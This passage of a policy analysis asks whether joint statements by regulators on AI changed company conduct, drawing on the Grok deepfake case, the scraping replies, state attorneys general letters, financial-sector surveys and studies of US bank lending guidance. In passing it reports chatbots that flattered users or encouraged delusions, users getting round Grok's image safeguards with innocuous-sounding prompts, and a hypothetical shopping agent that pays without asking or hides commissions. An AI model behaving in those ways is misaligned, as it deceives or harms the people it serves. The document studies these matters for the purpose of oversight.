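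The joint statement could do little about differences in legal powers, as the Inflection case shows. Seven EU countries had asked the Commission to review the deal, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled, in an unrelated case, that the Commission could not take on mergers from countries that had no power to review them. The CMA could therefore examine the deal but the Commission could not, although both had just promised to watch for the same risks.

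In the US, FTC staff published their report on the partnerships on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. They found that cloud companies had gained rights over the developers they invested in, and that developers had to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud services. They warned that this could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and for rivals to get computing power. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part, according to an FTC list of their statements. Ferguson became chair within days. The FTC does not appear to have challenged any of the three partnerships since.

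The two American signatories did act together once that month, filing a brief in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI that explained the law on people who sit on the boards of competing companies. Like the SafeRent brief, it was a joint filing in someone else's case.

The authorities' later cases were about how dominant companies treat AI rivals. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Meta, which had changed its terms to keep other companies' general-purpose chatbots off WhatsApp. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to order the company to restore access during the investigation, and in March Meta offered to let rivals back in for a fee. The case is close to what the enforcers had meant by fair dealing and interoperability. But Italy's competition authority, which had not signed, had already ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy.

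The Commission also opened an investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' articles and YouTube videos for its AI products. In October 2025, the UK's CMA had given Google's search business a special status that lets the CMA impose rules on it. In January 2026, the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their work out of Google's AI summaries without disappearing from its search results. These are the clearest signs of two signatories moving in the same direction. But both had recently gained new powers over the largest platforms, and publishers were complaining to both.

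In the US, restrictions on AI came out of an older case over Google's dominance in search, which the Justice Department filed in 2020 and won in August 2024. In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, which could include AI companies. In December he limited deals that make Google the default to one year. He refused the Justice Department's request to let publishers opt out of Google's AI products, a measure the CMA later proposed. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

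The four authorities largely agreed on the risks but not on how to respond. They did not intervene in the partnerships, though for different reasons, and the UK and EU took up publishers' complaints that an American judge had declined to act on. None of these is a joint case, and the authorities had stated in the joint statement that they were free to diverge. Three of the four officials who signed it had also left office by early 2025.

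### What a list of cases can show

The FTC filed its first unfair-discrimination charge in October 2022, six months before the joint statement, and three more in the 21 months between the statement and the change of administration. That is one every six months before the statement and one every seven months after it. Four cases are far too few for a reliable comparison, but they give no sign that the pledge sped up enforcement.

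Even if the rate had risen, the statement might not have been the cause. ChatGPT became popular in early 2023, and regulators in general began paying more attention to AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission signed neither the 2023 nor the 2024 statement, but it moved in the same direction as the FTC, fining two investment advisers a total of $400,000 in March 2024 for false claims about their use of AI.

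A short list of cases doesn't prove that a statement failed, either. If employers had tested their hiring software because of it and dropped the worst products, the EEOC would have had less to sue over. Since a complete success and a complete failure could both produce no cases, only evidence of how companies behaved can distinguish them.

The agencies also decide which cases to call AI cases. The EEOC linked the iTutorGroup case to its AI initiative in a press release, although it had not mentioned AI in court. A count of AI cases based on press releases would therefore be one higher than a count based on complaints.

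The decline after January 2025 is much easier to explain than anything before it. The EEOC and the FTC both cited the president's order when they dropped disparate-impact cases, and the FTC published 21 pages of reasons. No agency has published comparable evidence that it opened a case because of a joint statement, so the only evidence is the dates of the cases. The FTC filed the Coulter complaint in August 2024, for example, but its file number begins with 22, so staff had opened the matter by September 2022, at least six months before the statement. Sorting all of the agency's AI cases by file number would show how many it opened after signing, but not how many it would have opened anyway.

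## What companies did and said in response

Companies seldom explain publicly why they changed a product, and they are not required to say whether a joint statement influenced the change. The fullest account of their reactions comes from the data protection authorities that issued a joint statement on data scraping in August 2023. The authorities asked six companies, including Meta and X, to reply, and later reported what they heard.

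### What the platforms said about scraping

Over several months the authorities exchanged letters and held online meetings with "several" of the six companies. Two other parties approached them uninvited: the Mitigating Unauthorized Scraping Alliance, which works against scraping, and a commercial data-scraping company that wanted to describe its efforts to scrape lawfully. The authorities ended the exchange in October 2024 with the *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2024). It had 16 signatories, and *GPA’s Working Group Published Its Concluding Joint Statement on Data Scraping* lists the four newcomers as Guernsey, Monaco, Spain and Israel.

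The companies "generally confirmed" that they already had many of the recommended measures, such as limits on profile visits. They also described some that the authorities had not listed. One was to give accounts random web addresses, which a scraper has to guess, instead of sequential ones, which it can collect by counting upwards. Another was to vary page designs at random, so that a program written for one layout fails on the next.

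The companies also acknowledged difficulties in stopping scrapers. Some scrapers now use AI to imitate real users, and one that visits only a few profiles an hour looks much like an ordinary person. Controls strict enough to catch it would annoy everyone else.

None of this shows that the 2023 statement changed anything. The authorities did not publish the companies' replies or say which company had adopted which measure, or when. At least some measures were older than the statement. On 1 July 2023, almost eight weeks before the statement, X began limiting how many posts an account could read in a day, and its owner, Elon Musk, blamed scraping. Meta also had a reason to act before the statement, because Ireland's data protection authority had fined it €265 million in November 2022 after scrapers collected the details of about 533 million Facebook users.

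Platforms also lose money when rivals copy their data for free, and the authorities acknowledged that the companies were "motivated" to stop unauthorised scraping. In terms of the deterrence model, complying cost these companies little or even saved them money, so most would probably have complied without a statement. The authorities could have learned much more by asking each company when it introduced each measure.

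At the end of the concluding statement, the authorities thanked the companies for their openness, which they said had let them develop and share their expectations without "formal, resource-intensive enforcement action". The authorities could learn about scraping without running investigations, and the companies could deal with one group instead of a dozen separate regulators. But the authorities did not claim that scraping had declined, or that they would otherwise have brought cases.

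The exchange changed what the regulators asked for. Several companies had explained that they let some third parties collect data under contract but struggled to check what those parties did with it. The regulators replied that a contract can't make scraping lawful by itself, and that companies must monitor and enforce its terms. They recommended that companies share data through a controlled technical interface, which lets the company identify each user and log what data they take. They also extended their expectations to small businesses, which can afford some of the simpler tools.

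The companies and the authorities agreed less on AI training. The authorities asked the platforms about their own scraping and their use of scraped data to train language models, then reminded them that privacy law applies. The authorities reported no commitments from the companies on this point.

The later enforcement that is easiest to find also concerns AI training. In February 2025, Canada's privacy commissioner, one of the original twelve signatories, opened an investigation into X's use of personal information to train AI. But Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Faces Probe by Canada Over Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026) reports that a complaint prompted the case. None of the signatories appears to have penalised any of the six companies since 2023 for failing to keep scrapers out.

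### Grok and the statement on AI-generated images

The imagery statement that 61 authorities signed in February 2026 named no company, but the most prominent case at the time was Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI and built into X. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives a dated history of Grok, so readers can check whether the changes to it came before or after the statement.

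Grok had been able to generate images since August 2024 and edit them since about April 2025. In December 2025 xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's pictures. Users got past the safeguards with innocuous-sounding requests and produced sexualised images of real people, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million such images in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children. The Canadian commissioner did not endorse any particular figure.

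| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23–24 December 2025 | xAI adds the "Edit Image" button |
| 28 December | X and xAI start investigating the images |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom contacts X and asks for an explanation by 9 January |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation into X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 15 January | Ofcom acknowledges new safeguards that X has announced; Canada's privacy commissioner opens an investigation |
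| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation into X |
| 3 February | The ICO opens investigations into X and xAI |
| 17 February | Ireland's data protection authority announces an inquiry into X |
| 23 February | 61 authorities publish their joint statement |
| 11 June | Canada's commissioner finds that X and xAI broke privacy law |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation, which stays open |

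Six of these investigations had started before the joint statement came out. The statement also came 39 days after Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's announcement that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account creating intimate images of people, so it can't have caused the best-known changes to Grok. Three signatories, the Canadian, Irish and UK authorities, already had their own cases.

Measurements by AI Forensics, another nonprofit, suggest that much of the improvement came even earlier. Of more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, over half contained people in minimal clothing. In a sample from 13 and 14 January, the share was close to 10%. Ofcom had opened its investigation only a day or two before, although it had been pressing X for answers since 5 January.

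The actual cause of the fall is much harder to identify. X had restricted image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers on 9 January. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days, and Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) still listed both among the countries taking action later that month. Newspapers were covering the subject daily. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, by the law firm CMS, places X's limits on image editing after the investigations by Ofcom and California, so action by individual regulators came early enough to have contributed. Press coverage, the two governments' blocks and X's own worries about its reputation are also possible causes.

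The Canadian case produced the clearest commitments after February. X and xAI promised the commissioner quarterly reports and independent audits until the problem is fully resolved, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). They did so even though they rejected the findings and the commissioner cannot issue orders or fines. The commissioner had also recommended suspending the function until better safeguards were in place, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026), but the companies did not accept this.

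The companies may have made these promises partly because regulators elsewhere could fine them. Ofcom, for example, can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. The signatories of the imagery statement had also said they would try to share information about their approaches, so X and xAI could expect other authorities to take an interest in how they treated Canada. This is the most plausible way the statement could have helped, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The Canadian investigation began more than five weeks before the statement and would have gone ahead without it.

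The commissioner and the companies disagreed mainly over who was responsible for the images. X and xAI argued that a user who asks for an image decides how to use the personal information in it, often for personal or artistic purposes. The commissioner answered that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially, so they had to make sure the people pictured had consented. The commissioner's argument is more convincing, because xAI did much more than supply a tool, as a paintbrush maker does. Its system collected the photograph and produced the image. The commissioner also concluded that the companies had not yet shown that their safeguards worked. X had counted 126 posts that it removed after reports from Canadian users, while xAI had no reliable way to produce a similar count for its separate Grok app.

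The UK cases show why overlapping remits can be useful even when regulators publish nothing together. In an update on the day the ICO announced its investigations, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. The Online Safety Act generally covers chatbots only if they let users share content with each other, search several websites, or generate pornography. The ICO could investigate because data protection law applies to xAI's use of people's photographs wherever they end up. The two regulators had been in close contact, and each announced its own part.

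Ofcom's investigation was slow, and by October 2026 it had not produced even a provisional finding against X, but it did lead to a change on the platform. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that under certain conditions accounts that had not proved their age could see pornography on X, and that X fixed this immediately once Ofcom raised it. The fault was unrelated to Grok. Ofcom found it only because it was using its formal powers to gather evidence, which a joint statement does not give regulators.

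The imagery statement may have had more influence on companies that were not under investigation. A small developer that had never heard of the ICO might, for example, have added a way to request removal of an image. A researcher could test for such influence by giving the same requests to a range of image generators every month and checking whether more of them refused after February 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy, Ofcom announced in February that its researchers would do something similar for X and Grok, using accounts and devices it managed. Nobody appears to have run such tests across the market before and after the statement.

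### Letters from American attorneys general

US state attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection laws. They often write to companies together, and the letters they publish are joint statements. On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general, including some from US territories, wrote to twelve AI companies about children's safety. The recipients included Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as makers of companion chatbots such as Chai AI and Replika.

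Eleven days after Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, the attorneys general warned that they would use all their powers against companies that knowingly harmed children. They asked no questions and set no deadline. Four days later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or have inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers.

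The timing of Meta's change is consistent with the letter having influenced it, but other events could easily explain it too. Meta had already removed the passages about children from its rules after Reuters asked about them, and a US senator had announced an inquiry the day after Reuters published its article. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT a week after the letter, but also a week after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. The letter was one of several sources of pressure, and the others were more specific.

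In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent a second, much more demanding letter to 13 companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to testing models for this behaviour before release and telling users when they had been exposed to harmful answers. They also wanted independent auditors to be free to publish their findings without the company's approval.

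The two letters and the regulators' other requests for answers differ in what they asked of companies, and in how much the public learned.

| Text | Named companies | Deadline | What the companies had to supply | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping statement, August 2023 | 6 | One month | An account of how they complied | An anonymous summary after 14 months |
| Attorneys general, August 2025 | 12 | None | Nothing | Whatever companies chose to announce |
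| Attorneys general, December 2025 | 13 | 16 January 2026 | A commitment to listed safeguards | No official summary of the replies |
| Ofcom's contact with X, January 2026 | 1 | Four days | An explanation of the steps it had taken | That X replied on time |
| Imagery statement, February 2026 | None | None | Nothing | Nothing about individual companies |

A deadline is most useful when regulators publish how companies responded. The attorneys general could have listed the companies that had committed to each safeguard, and the others would have had to explain themselves. Without a list, a company that ignored the deadline may look the same to the public as one that agreed to every safeguard.

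It isn't clear that the law already required every safeguard in the December letter. A state can sue a company for deceiving its customers, but it would have more trouble finding a law that entitles outside auditors to publish what they like. Companies could reasonably commit to some items and decline others, so a single yes or no by a given date would be weaker evidence of their conduct than it appears.

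Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI, on 8 January 2026, accusing it of harming children. The suit can't have been a response to the company missing the deadline in the December letter, which was still eight days away. Kentucky would have needed time to prepare the suit, and private lawsuits by families had been drawing attention to the company since 2024.

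Still, there is a reason to think that companies should take these letters more seriously than the statements by US federal agencies. A new president redirected all nine federal signatories within months. Attorneys general from both parties signed the letters, and voters in 43 states elect theirs, so no one person can call them all off. If each of 42 signatories had only a 1% chance of suing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one lawsuit would be

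1 − 0.99⁴² ≈ 34%

The real figure could be higher or lower, because the attorneys general follow the same scandals and read each other's complaints, and some may leave the work to larger states. One state's lawsuit also usually recovers penalties only for what happened in that state. But a company that planned to wait for a change of government would have to wait for all 42 governments to change.

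### What surveys can detect

Surveys could in principle show whether a whole industry has changed, including the companies that never make the news. The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed financial firms about AI since 2019. Their third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), drew on 118 firms. Data protection was the regulatory constraint on AI that firms cited most, at 62% (23% called it large, 29% medium and 10% small). For the FCA's Consumer Duty, the total was 49% (5% large, 21% medium and 23% small).

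A third of firms said that data protection imposed a heavy burden. Fewer complained of a lack of clarity, which they mentioned most often about intellectual property (18%), the Consumer Duty (13%) and rules on resilience and cyber security (11%). A joint statement can explain rules but can't make them lighter, so even a very good one from the ICO and the FCA would have addressed only a small part of these firms' concerns. Intellectual property, the subject they most often found unclear, is outside both regulators' main responsibilities.

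The ICO and the FCA published just such a statement in June 2025, and the two regulators behind the survey released their next one, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. It might seem a simple matter to compare the 62% in 2024 with the same figure two years later. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the share had fallen to 50% among 100 firms. If both surveys had drawn their firms at random, the standard error of the difference would be

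√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 118 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 100) ≈ 6.7 percentage points

Chance alone would produce gaps of up to about 13 points in most pairs of surveys, so even a 12-point fall could mean nothing.

The firms surveyed were not chosen at random. The 2026 survey was voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, and the firms that answer may differ from year to year. The 2024 results are anonymous and grouped by sector, so outsiders can't follow a single firm from one survey to the next. Some firms may also hesitate to tell their supervisor that its rules are burdensome.

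Even a large and reliable fall would have several possible causes. In 2025 Parliament relaxed data protection law's limits on automated decisions, ministers were pressing regulators to support growth, and AI became much better and more familiar. These changes gave firms more reason to use AI, whatever the regulators said. The share of firms using it rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, before the joint statement appeared, and then to 86% in 2026 (Jakubowski, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, 2026). Researchers could isolate the statement's effect more easily by asking firms whether they had read it and what they had done as a result, then comparing those that had read it with similar firms that had not.

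The 2026 survey may be more useful as a starting point for judging the DRCF members' statement on personal AI agents, which came out four days later. It found that 80% of firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix News, 2026) that cites the Financial Times. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to carry out trades within a year. However, these figures cover agents that work for financial firms, and the DRCF members were writing mainly about agents that act for consumers. The 2% is also not comparable with the 2% in the 2024 survey, which was the share of AI uses, not firms, that made decisions entirely on their own.

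A bank that wants to follow a joint statement in full may also be unable to change how its AI behaves, because the regulators that signed it may have no authority over the developer. In 2026, firms reported that third parties provided 53% of the AI systems they considered most important. Only 24% said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier.

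### Help for one firm at a time

The DRCF has also tried giving advice to individual companies. In April 2024 it started the AI and Digital Hub, a government-funded 12-month pilot in which a company whose question fell under more than one regulator's remit could get free informal advice from all four regulators. According to the DRCF, the Hub helped 17 organisations, from small start-ups to established companies, and had published seven anonymous case studies by April 2025, with two more due the following month. The case studies covered subjects including age checks on social platforms, AI tools for financial advisers and health discussion forums.

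Seventeen is few compared with the 750 developers and users of generative AI that the DRCF surveyed for another project in the same year. But a company that asks about its own product gets an answer it can act on. Trolley's maker could have asked the Hub how to show its commissions in a way that satisfied the CMA, the ICO and the FCA, and competitors could have read the anonymous case study and done the same.

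The DRCF was still evaluating the pilot when it reported these figures. Its annual report included praise from an entrepreneur and a magazine, which is little evidence of whether the companies launched safer products or launched sooner. The Hub would be easier to evaluate than a joint statement because the DRCF knows who received the advice. It could compare those 17 organisations with similar applicants it turned away, and ask both groups a year later what they had changed.

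## A measured case: the 2013 US guidance on risky bank lending

Economists have made a comparison of that kind for joint guidance on bank lending, though nobody appears to have published one for a joint statement on AI. In March 2013 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued guidance on loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. Like other supervisory guidance, it was not binding. Private equity firms and other lenders outside the agencies' remits were making the same kind of loan, so economists could compare the banks with them.

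### What the agencies asked of banks

A leveraged loan is a loan to a heavily indebted company. Many of these loans fund buyouts, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed money that the company then has to repay. If a company earns $50 million a year before interest, tax and similar deductions, and a buyout leaves it owing $250 million, its debt is five times its earnings. The agencies described debt above four times earnings as a common feature of leveraged loans, and warned that a ratio above six would be a concern in most industries. But they let each bank write its own definition of a leveraged loan.

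Leveraged lending was growing fast, banks were checking borrowers less carefully, and more of the money was coming from unregulated investors. The agencies thought this resembled the mortgage market before the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. They wanted banks to limit and monitor their total exposure and to check that each borrower could bring its debt down to a sustainable level "over a reasonable period", all of which a bank could easily persuade itself it was already doing.

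Almost 20 months later, on 7 November 2014, the agencies published eight pages of clarifications (FDIC, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for Implementing March 2013 Interagency Guidance*, 2014). The agencies explained that the guidance also covered loans that a bank buys from other lenders and loans that it makes only to sell on. This mattered because banks usually share large loans among a group of lenders, called a syndicate, and often keep little of the risk. On the same day, the agencies announced that their annual review of large loans had found "serious deficiencies" in how banks made and managed leveraged loans (Federal Reserve, *Credit risk in the Shared National Credit portfolio is high*, 2014).

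### How the comparison works

For difference-in-differences, the comparison group here is the lenders that the guidance did not cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that banks made 100 leveraged loans a quarter before the guidance and 70 afterwards, while other lenders went from 100 to 90. The estimated effect of the guidance is

(70 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −20 loans a quarter

This estimate depends on the usual assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the guidance. It also depends on the guidance not affecting the other lenders, which is doubtful because a company that a bank turns away can go to one of them.

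Suppose that 10 of the other lenders' 90 loans went to companies that banks had turned away. Without the guidance, the banks would have made 80 loans and the other lenders 80. The guidance therefore reduced bank lending by 10 loans, half the estimate, and left total lending unchanged at 160. An economist who looked only at the estimate would wrongly conclude that the guidance had prevented 20 risky loans a quarter.

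### Who cut back, and when

The most direct study of the guidance is *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018). They first released the paper in 2017, when all three worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Macroprudential policies aim to protect the whole financial system instead of one bank at a time.

The research used DealScan, a commercial database that records the date, size, lenders and interest rate of large corporate loans. The agencies had not defined a leveraged loan, so the 2016 blog post counted loans that cost the borrower at least 250 basis points (2.5 percentage points) more than LIBOR, the benchmark interest rate at the time. Lenders charge risky companies more, so the interest rate is a rough measure of risk.

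The study compared nonbank lenders with banks, and looked separately at the banks overseen by the Federal Reserve's committee for institutions that could threaten US financial stability. Examiners watch these banks more closely than any others. The study also divided the years into three periods: before the guidance, between the guidance and the clarifications, and after them.

The guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the clarifications. The result depended heavily on the choice of periods. The earlier blog post plotted total leveraged lending, which peaked around the first quarter of 2013 and then fell, so the guidance seemed to have had an immediate effect. The paper showed that the banks the agencies could influence most did not respond until late 2014. Researchers could make the same mistake with a joint statement on AI if they date its effect from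 a market's peak.

Some borrowers moved to nonbanks. Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks lent more carelessly than banks. But nonbanks also borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to finance their new lending, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks indirectly, though a bank is usually safer lending to a fund than to the companies the fund lends to, because the fund's investors lose money first. Kim and colleagues concluded that the guidance had reduced banks' leveraged lending, but that it was less clear whether it had made the financial system safer.

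These results fit three of the deterrence model's four predictions: closely supervised firms respond most, vague texts have little effect until the signatories clarify them, and activity moves to firms outside the signatories' remits. The paper does not cover the fourth, that effects fade when priorities change, because it was published before the agencies changed course.

### A disagreement about which banks responded

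Calem, Correa and Lee (2017), in *Prudential policies and their impact on credit in the United States*, reached the same conclusion about timing with different data. They used US bank supervisors' registry of large syndicated loans to calculate the share of each lender's new term loans that went to speculative-grade borrowers (companies whose credit ratings mark them as risky). Their main sample covered the end of 2009 to the third quarter of 2015.

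They found no reliable effect of the 2013 guidance. The share of risky loans at banks rose in the first quarter after it took effect. After the November 2014 clarifications, the share fell by 15 to 26 percentage points, depending on how many quarters they counted. They found no corresponding fall at nonbanks.

Kim and colleagues found a response mainly at large, closely supervised banks, but Calem and colleagues found that banks in general cut back, including foreign banks and banks that did not take part in the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests. Different definitions may explain part of the difference. Calem and colleagues identified risky loans by the borrower's credit rating, whereas the blog post by Kim and colleagues used the interest rate, so the same loan could count as risky in one and not in the other. The two studies also grouped banks differently, and many banks that took the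 stress tests were not among the few that the Federal Reserve supervised most closely.

Calem and colleagues' measure is also poor at detecting loans that move to nonbanks. Nonbanks in the registry already lent almost exclusively to speculative-grade companies, so the risky share of their lending could hardly rise, however many new borrowers they gained. The registry also left out loans that nonbanks arranged themselves. So the study's finding of no effect at nonbanks is only weak evidence against the migration that Kim and colleagues found.

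The 2015 stress tests do not seem to explain the cutback, because banks that did not take them cut back too. The tests were announced just before the clarifications and included a scenario in which risky corporate debt lost much of its value, which could have discouraged banks from making such loans. Less encouragingly for the agencies, neither the guidance nor the clarifications showed an effect on loans to companies rated CCC or lower, the riskiest group. Most of the fall was in loans rated BB or B.

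Neither paper can separate the effect of the clarifications from the effect of what examiners were doing at the same time. Calem and colleagues suggested that the clarifications could be the culmination of months of discussion between regulators and banks. The critical review of large loans appeared on the same day as the clarifications. A bank that cut its lending in early 2015 may have done so because the text was clearer, because an examiner had criticised its loans, or both. The evidence therefore supports clear guidance backed by examiners, but does not show that clear wording alone would have been enough.

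### The 2006 guidance on property loans

An earlier joint text gives some idea of what specific numbers can add. In January 2006 US bank regulators published draft guidance on commercial property loans, such as those for offices, shops and building sites. They proposed to look more closely at any bank whose commercial property loans exceeded 300% of its capital, the money that absorbs its losses, or whose construction loans exceeded 100%. They said these ratios were not limits. After banks complained, the final version of December 2006 applied the 300% test only to banks whose property lending had also grown by more than half in three years. This change exempted few banks.

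Bassett and Marsh (2014), in *Assessing Targeted Macroprudential Financial Regulation*, compared banks above and below the 300% line, using the quarterly reports that all US banks file. After the guidance became final, property lending grew about 2.1 percentage points a quarter more slowly at banks above the line than at the others, or roughly 8 points a year. But lending at banks above the line had already been growing 0.9 points a quarter more slowly, after adjustment for local economic conditions and the quality of each bank's loans. Only the remaining 1.2 points a quarter, or a little under 5 a year, can be credited to the final guidance.

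Banks reacted to this guidance sooner than to the leveraged lending guidance. Those far above the proposed threshold began to slow their lending while the guidance was still a draft, probably because they expected to exceed any threshold the regulators chose. Those just above the proposed threshold waited, perhaps hoping the regulators would raise it. Once the guidance was final, both groups slowed their lending at about the same rate.

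The numbers also had side effects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2011 that examiners often treated the ratios as strict caps and sometimes calculated them wrongly. Banks above the line also changed other kinds of lending, which the regulators had not asked them to do. Their business loans grew about 0.7 percentage points a quarter more slowly than before, and their consumer loans about 0.6 points faster.

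The property crash and the financial crisis weaken this evidence because they began soon after the guidance. Construction lending collapsed so quickly that banks above and below the 100% line cut back alike. Bassett and Marsh also excluded banks that later failed. However, they found that the shift between types of lending did not occur at similar banks during and after the 2001 recession, which suggests that it was not simply how such banks behave in a downturn.

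| Study | Joint text | Measure | Who cut back | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 2013 guidance on leveraged loans | Leveraged lending by banks and nonbanks | Mainly large, closely supervised banks | After the clarifications |
| Calem and colleagues | 2013 guidance on leveraged loans | Risky loans as a share of each lender's new term loans | Banks in general | After the clarifications |
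| Bassett and Marsh | 2006 guidance on property loans | Growth in property lending | Banks above the 300% line | From the draft onwards |

Economists in the Federal Reserve System wrote all three papers, and the Federal Reserve was one of the agencies that issued the guidance. They had better data than most outsiders, and possibly an interest in finding that guidance works. But they also reported the long delay, the migration to nonbanks and the side effects, which did not reflect well on the Federal Reserve.

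There seems to be no comparable study of the two joint statements that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued in January and February 2023 about the risks of crypto-assets to banks. Such a study would be hard to do because few banks had much crypto business, and two of the most prominent, Silvergate and Signature, collapsed within weeks of the second statement. The failure of the crypto exchange FTX two months before the first statement had also given every bank a reason to be cautious. All three agencies withdrew from the statements in 2025.

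### How the guidance ended

The leveraged lending guidance ran into legal trouble because it had worked too much like a rule. Senator Pat Toomey asked the GAO whether it counted as one under the Congressional Review Act, which requires federal agencies to send new rules to Congress so that it can vote to overturn them. The three agencies had never sent it. On 19 October 2017 the GAO said that the guidance was a rule under the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO Issues Opinions on Applicability of Congressional Review Act*.

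A text can therefore count as a rule under this Act even if it does not bind firms. Cleary Gottlieb's memo *GAO Determines Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance Is a Rule* (2017) pointed out that agencies had rarely sent supervisory guidance to Congress, so the GAO's opinion could expose much more of it to challenge.

In September 2018 five agencies, including the three behind the guidance, jointly published the *Interagency Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance* (OCC, 2018). They confirmed that guidance does not have the force of law and that they do not take enforcement actions based on it, according to *Agencies Issue Statement Reaffirming Role of Supervisory Guidance*, a release from the NCUA, the credit union regulator. Reg Report's *Letter reinforces statement on 'supervisory guidance'* (2018) adds that examiners would not criticise a bank for a "violation" of guidance,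 and that the agencies intended to limit the use of numerical thresholds. Limiting thresholds would protect banks from examiners who treat a guideline as a cap, as some had with the property ratios. It would also discourage the most specific kind of wording, which the property case suggests can change banks' behaviour quickly.

The OCC and the FDIC withdrew the leveraged lending guidance and its clarifications on 5 December 2025. The Federal Reserve did not join the announcement. The OCC (2025) said the guidance was too restrictive and covered some loans to financially strong companies. It also said that Congress had never received the guidance, and that the guidance had pushed leveraged lending to nonbanks, outside the regulators' reach.

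Kim and colleagues had found some of that migration to nonbanks, but the OCC's explanation goes further than their evidence. Nonbank lending can also grow because investors want higher returns or because companies prefer lenders who decide quickly. Nobody has worked out how much of the growth over the 12 years came from the guidance. Migration is not necessarily a reason to drop guidance, since Congress could instead have given regulators more authority over nonbanks, which the agencies could not do themselves.

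The two agencies replaced the guidance with eight general principles, and again told each bank to define a leveraged loan for itself. They promised to publish any future guidance in draft and consider comments. The OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025), a bulletin to banks, explained that examiners would still review how banks check borrowers, rate risks and set money aside for losses. If banks regain market share from nonbanks, that would be some evidence that the effect of the guidance faded when the signatories' priorities changed. No study of lending since the withdrawal appears to have been published yet.

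### Would the same thing happen with AI?

Four conditions helped the banking guidance have an effect or allowed economists to measure one, and most joint statements on AI meet few of them.

The largest American banks have examiners who work with them all year, see their internal records and can lower their supervisory ratings. Smaller banks are also examined regularly, so even if Calem and colleagues are right that many kinds of bank responded, every US bank they studied could expect another examination. Most AI developers have no such examiner. Meta's agreement to let the ICO monitor Muse, and the quarterly reports that X and xAI promised Canada's privacy commissioner, are closer to supervision, but each covers one product and one regulator. Banks and insurers that use AI are more like the banks in the 2013 case, because their existing supervisors can ask them about it. A change in how a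 bank uses AI after a joint statement would therefore be weak evidence that a similar statement would change the behaviour of a shopping app's developer.

Economists could also count loans. Each one has a date, a price, a borrower and a lender, and the records went back years before the guidance. Some AI conduct is almost as easy to count. A researcher could give Trolley, the invented shopping agent, 100 errands a month and record how often it paid without asking or hid a commission. To do the same for "robust safeguards", the researcher would first have to decide what counts as robust. The records also have to start before the statement comes out. That is already impossible for Muse, the product that prompted the UK regulators' October 2026 statement, because it launched in the UK after the statement. A researcher could still compare how Muse behaves in the UK and the US, but Meta may have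 made the same changes in both countries.

With a clear threshold, a firm knows whether a text applies to it. Regulators could write that an agent should ask the customer before any payment over £50, which is much easier to check than a request for "appropriate" approval. But firms also adjust their behaviour to the threshold. Bassett and Marsh noted that banks just below the 300% ratio might slow their lending to avoid crossing it, which would make the effect harder to measure. Trolley's maker could respond to a £50 threshold by splitting a £90 purchase into two payments of £45. Regulators would need to anticipate this, for example by applying the threshold to each errand instead of each payment, and to update the amount as agents and prices change.

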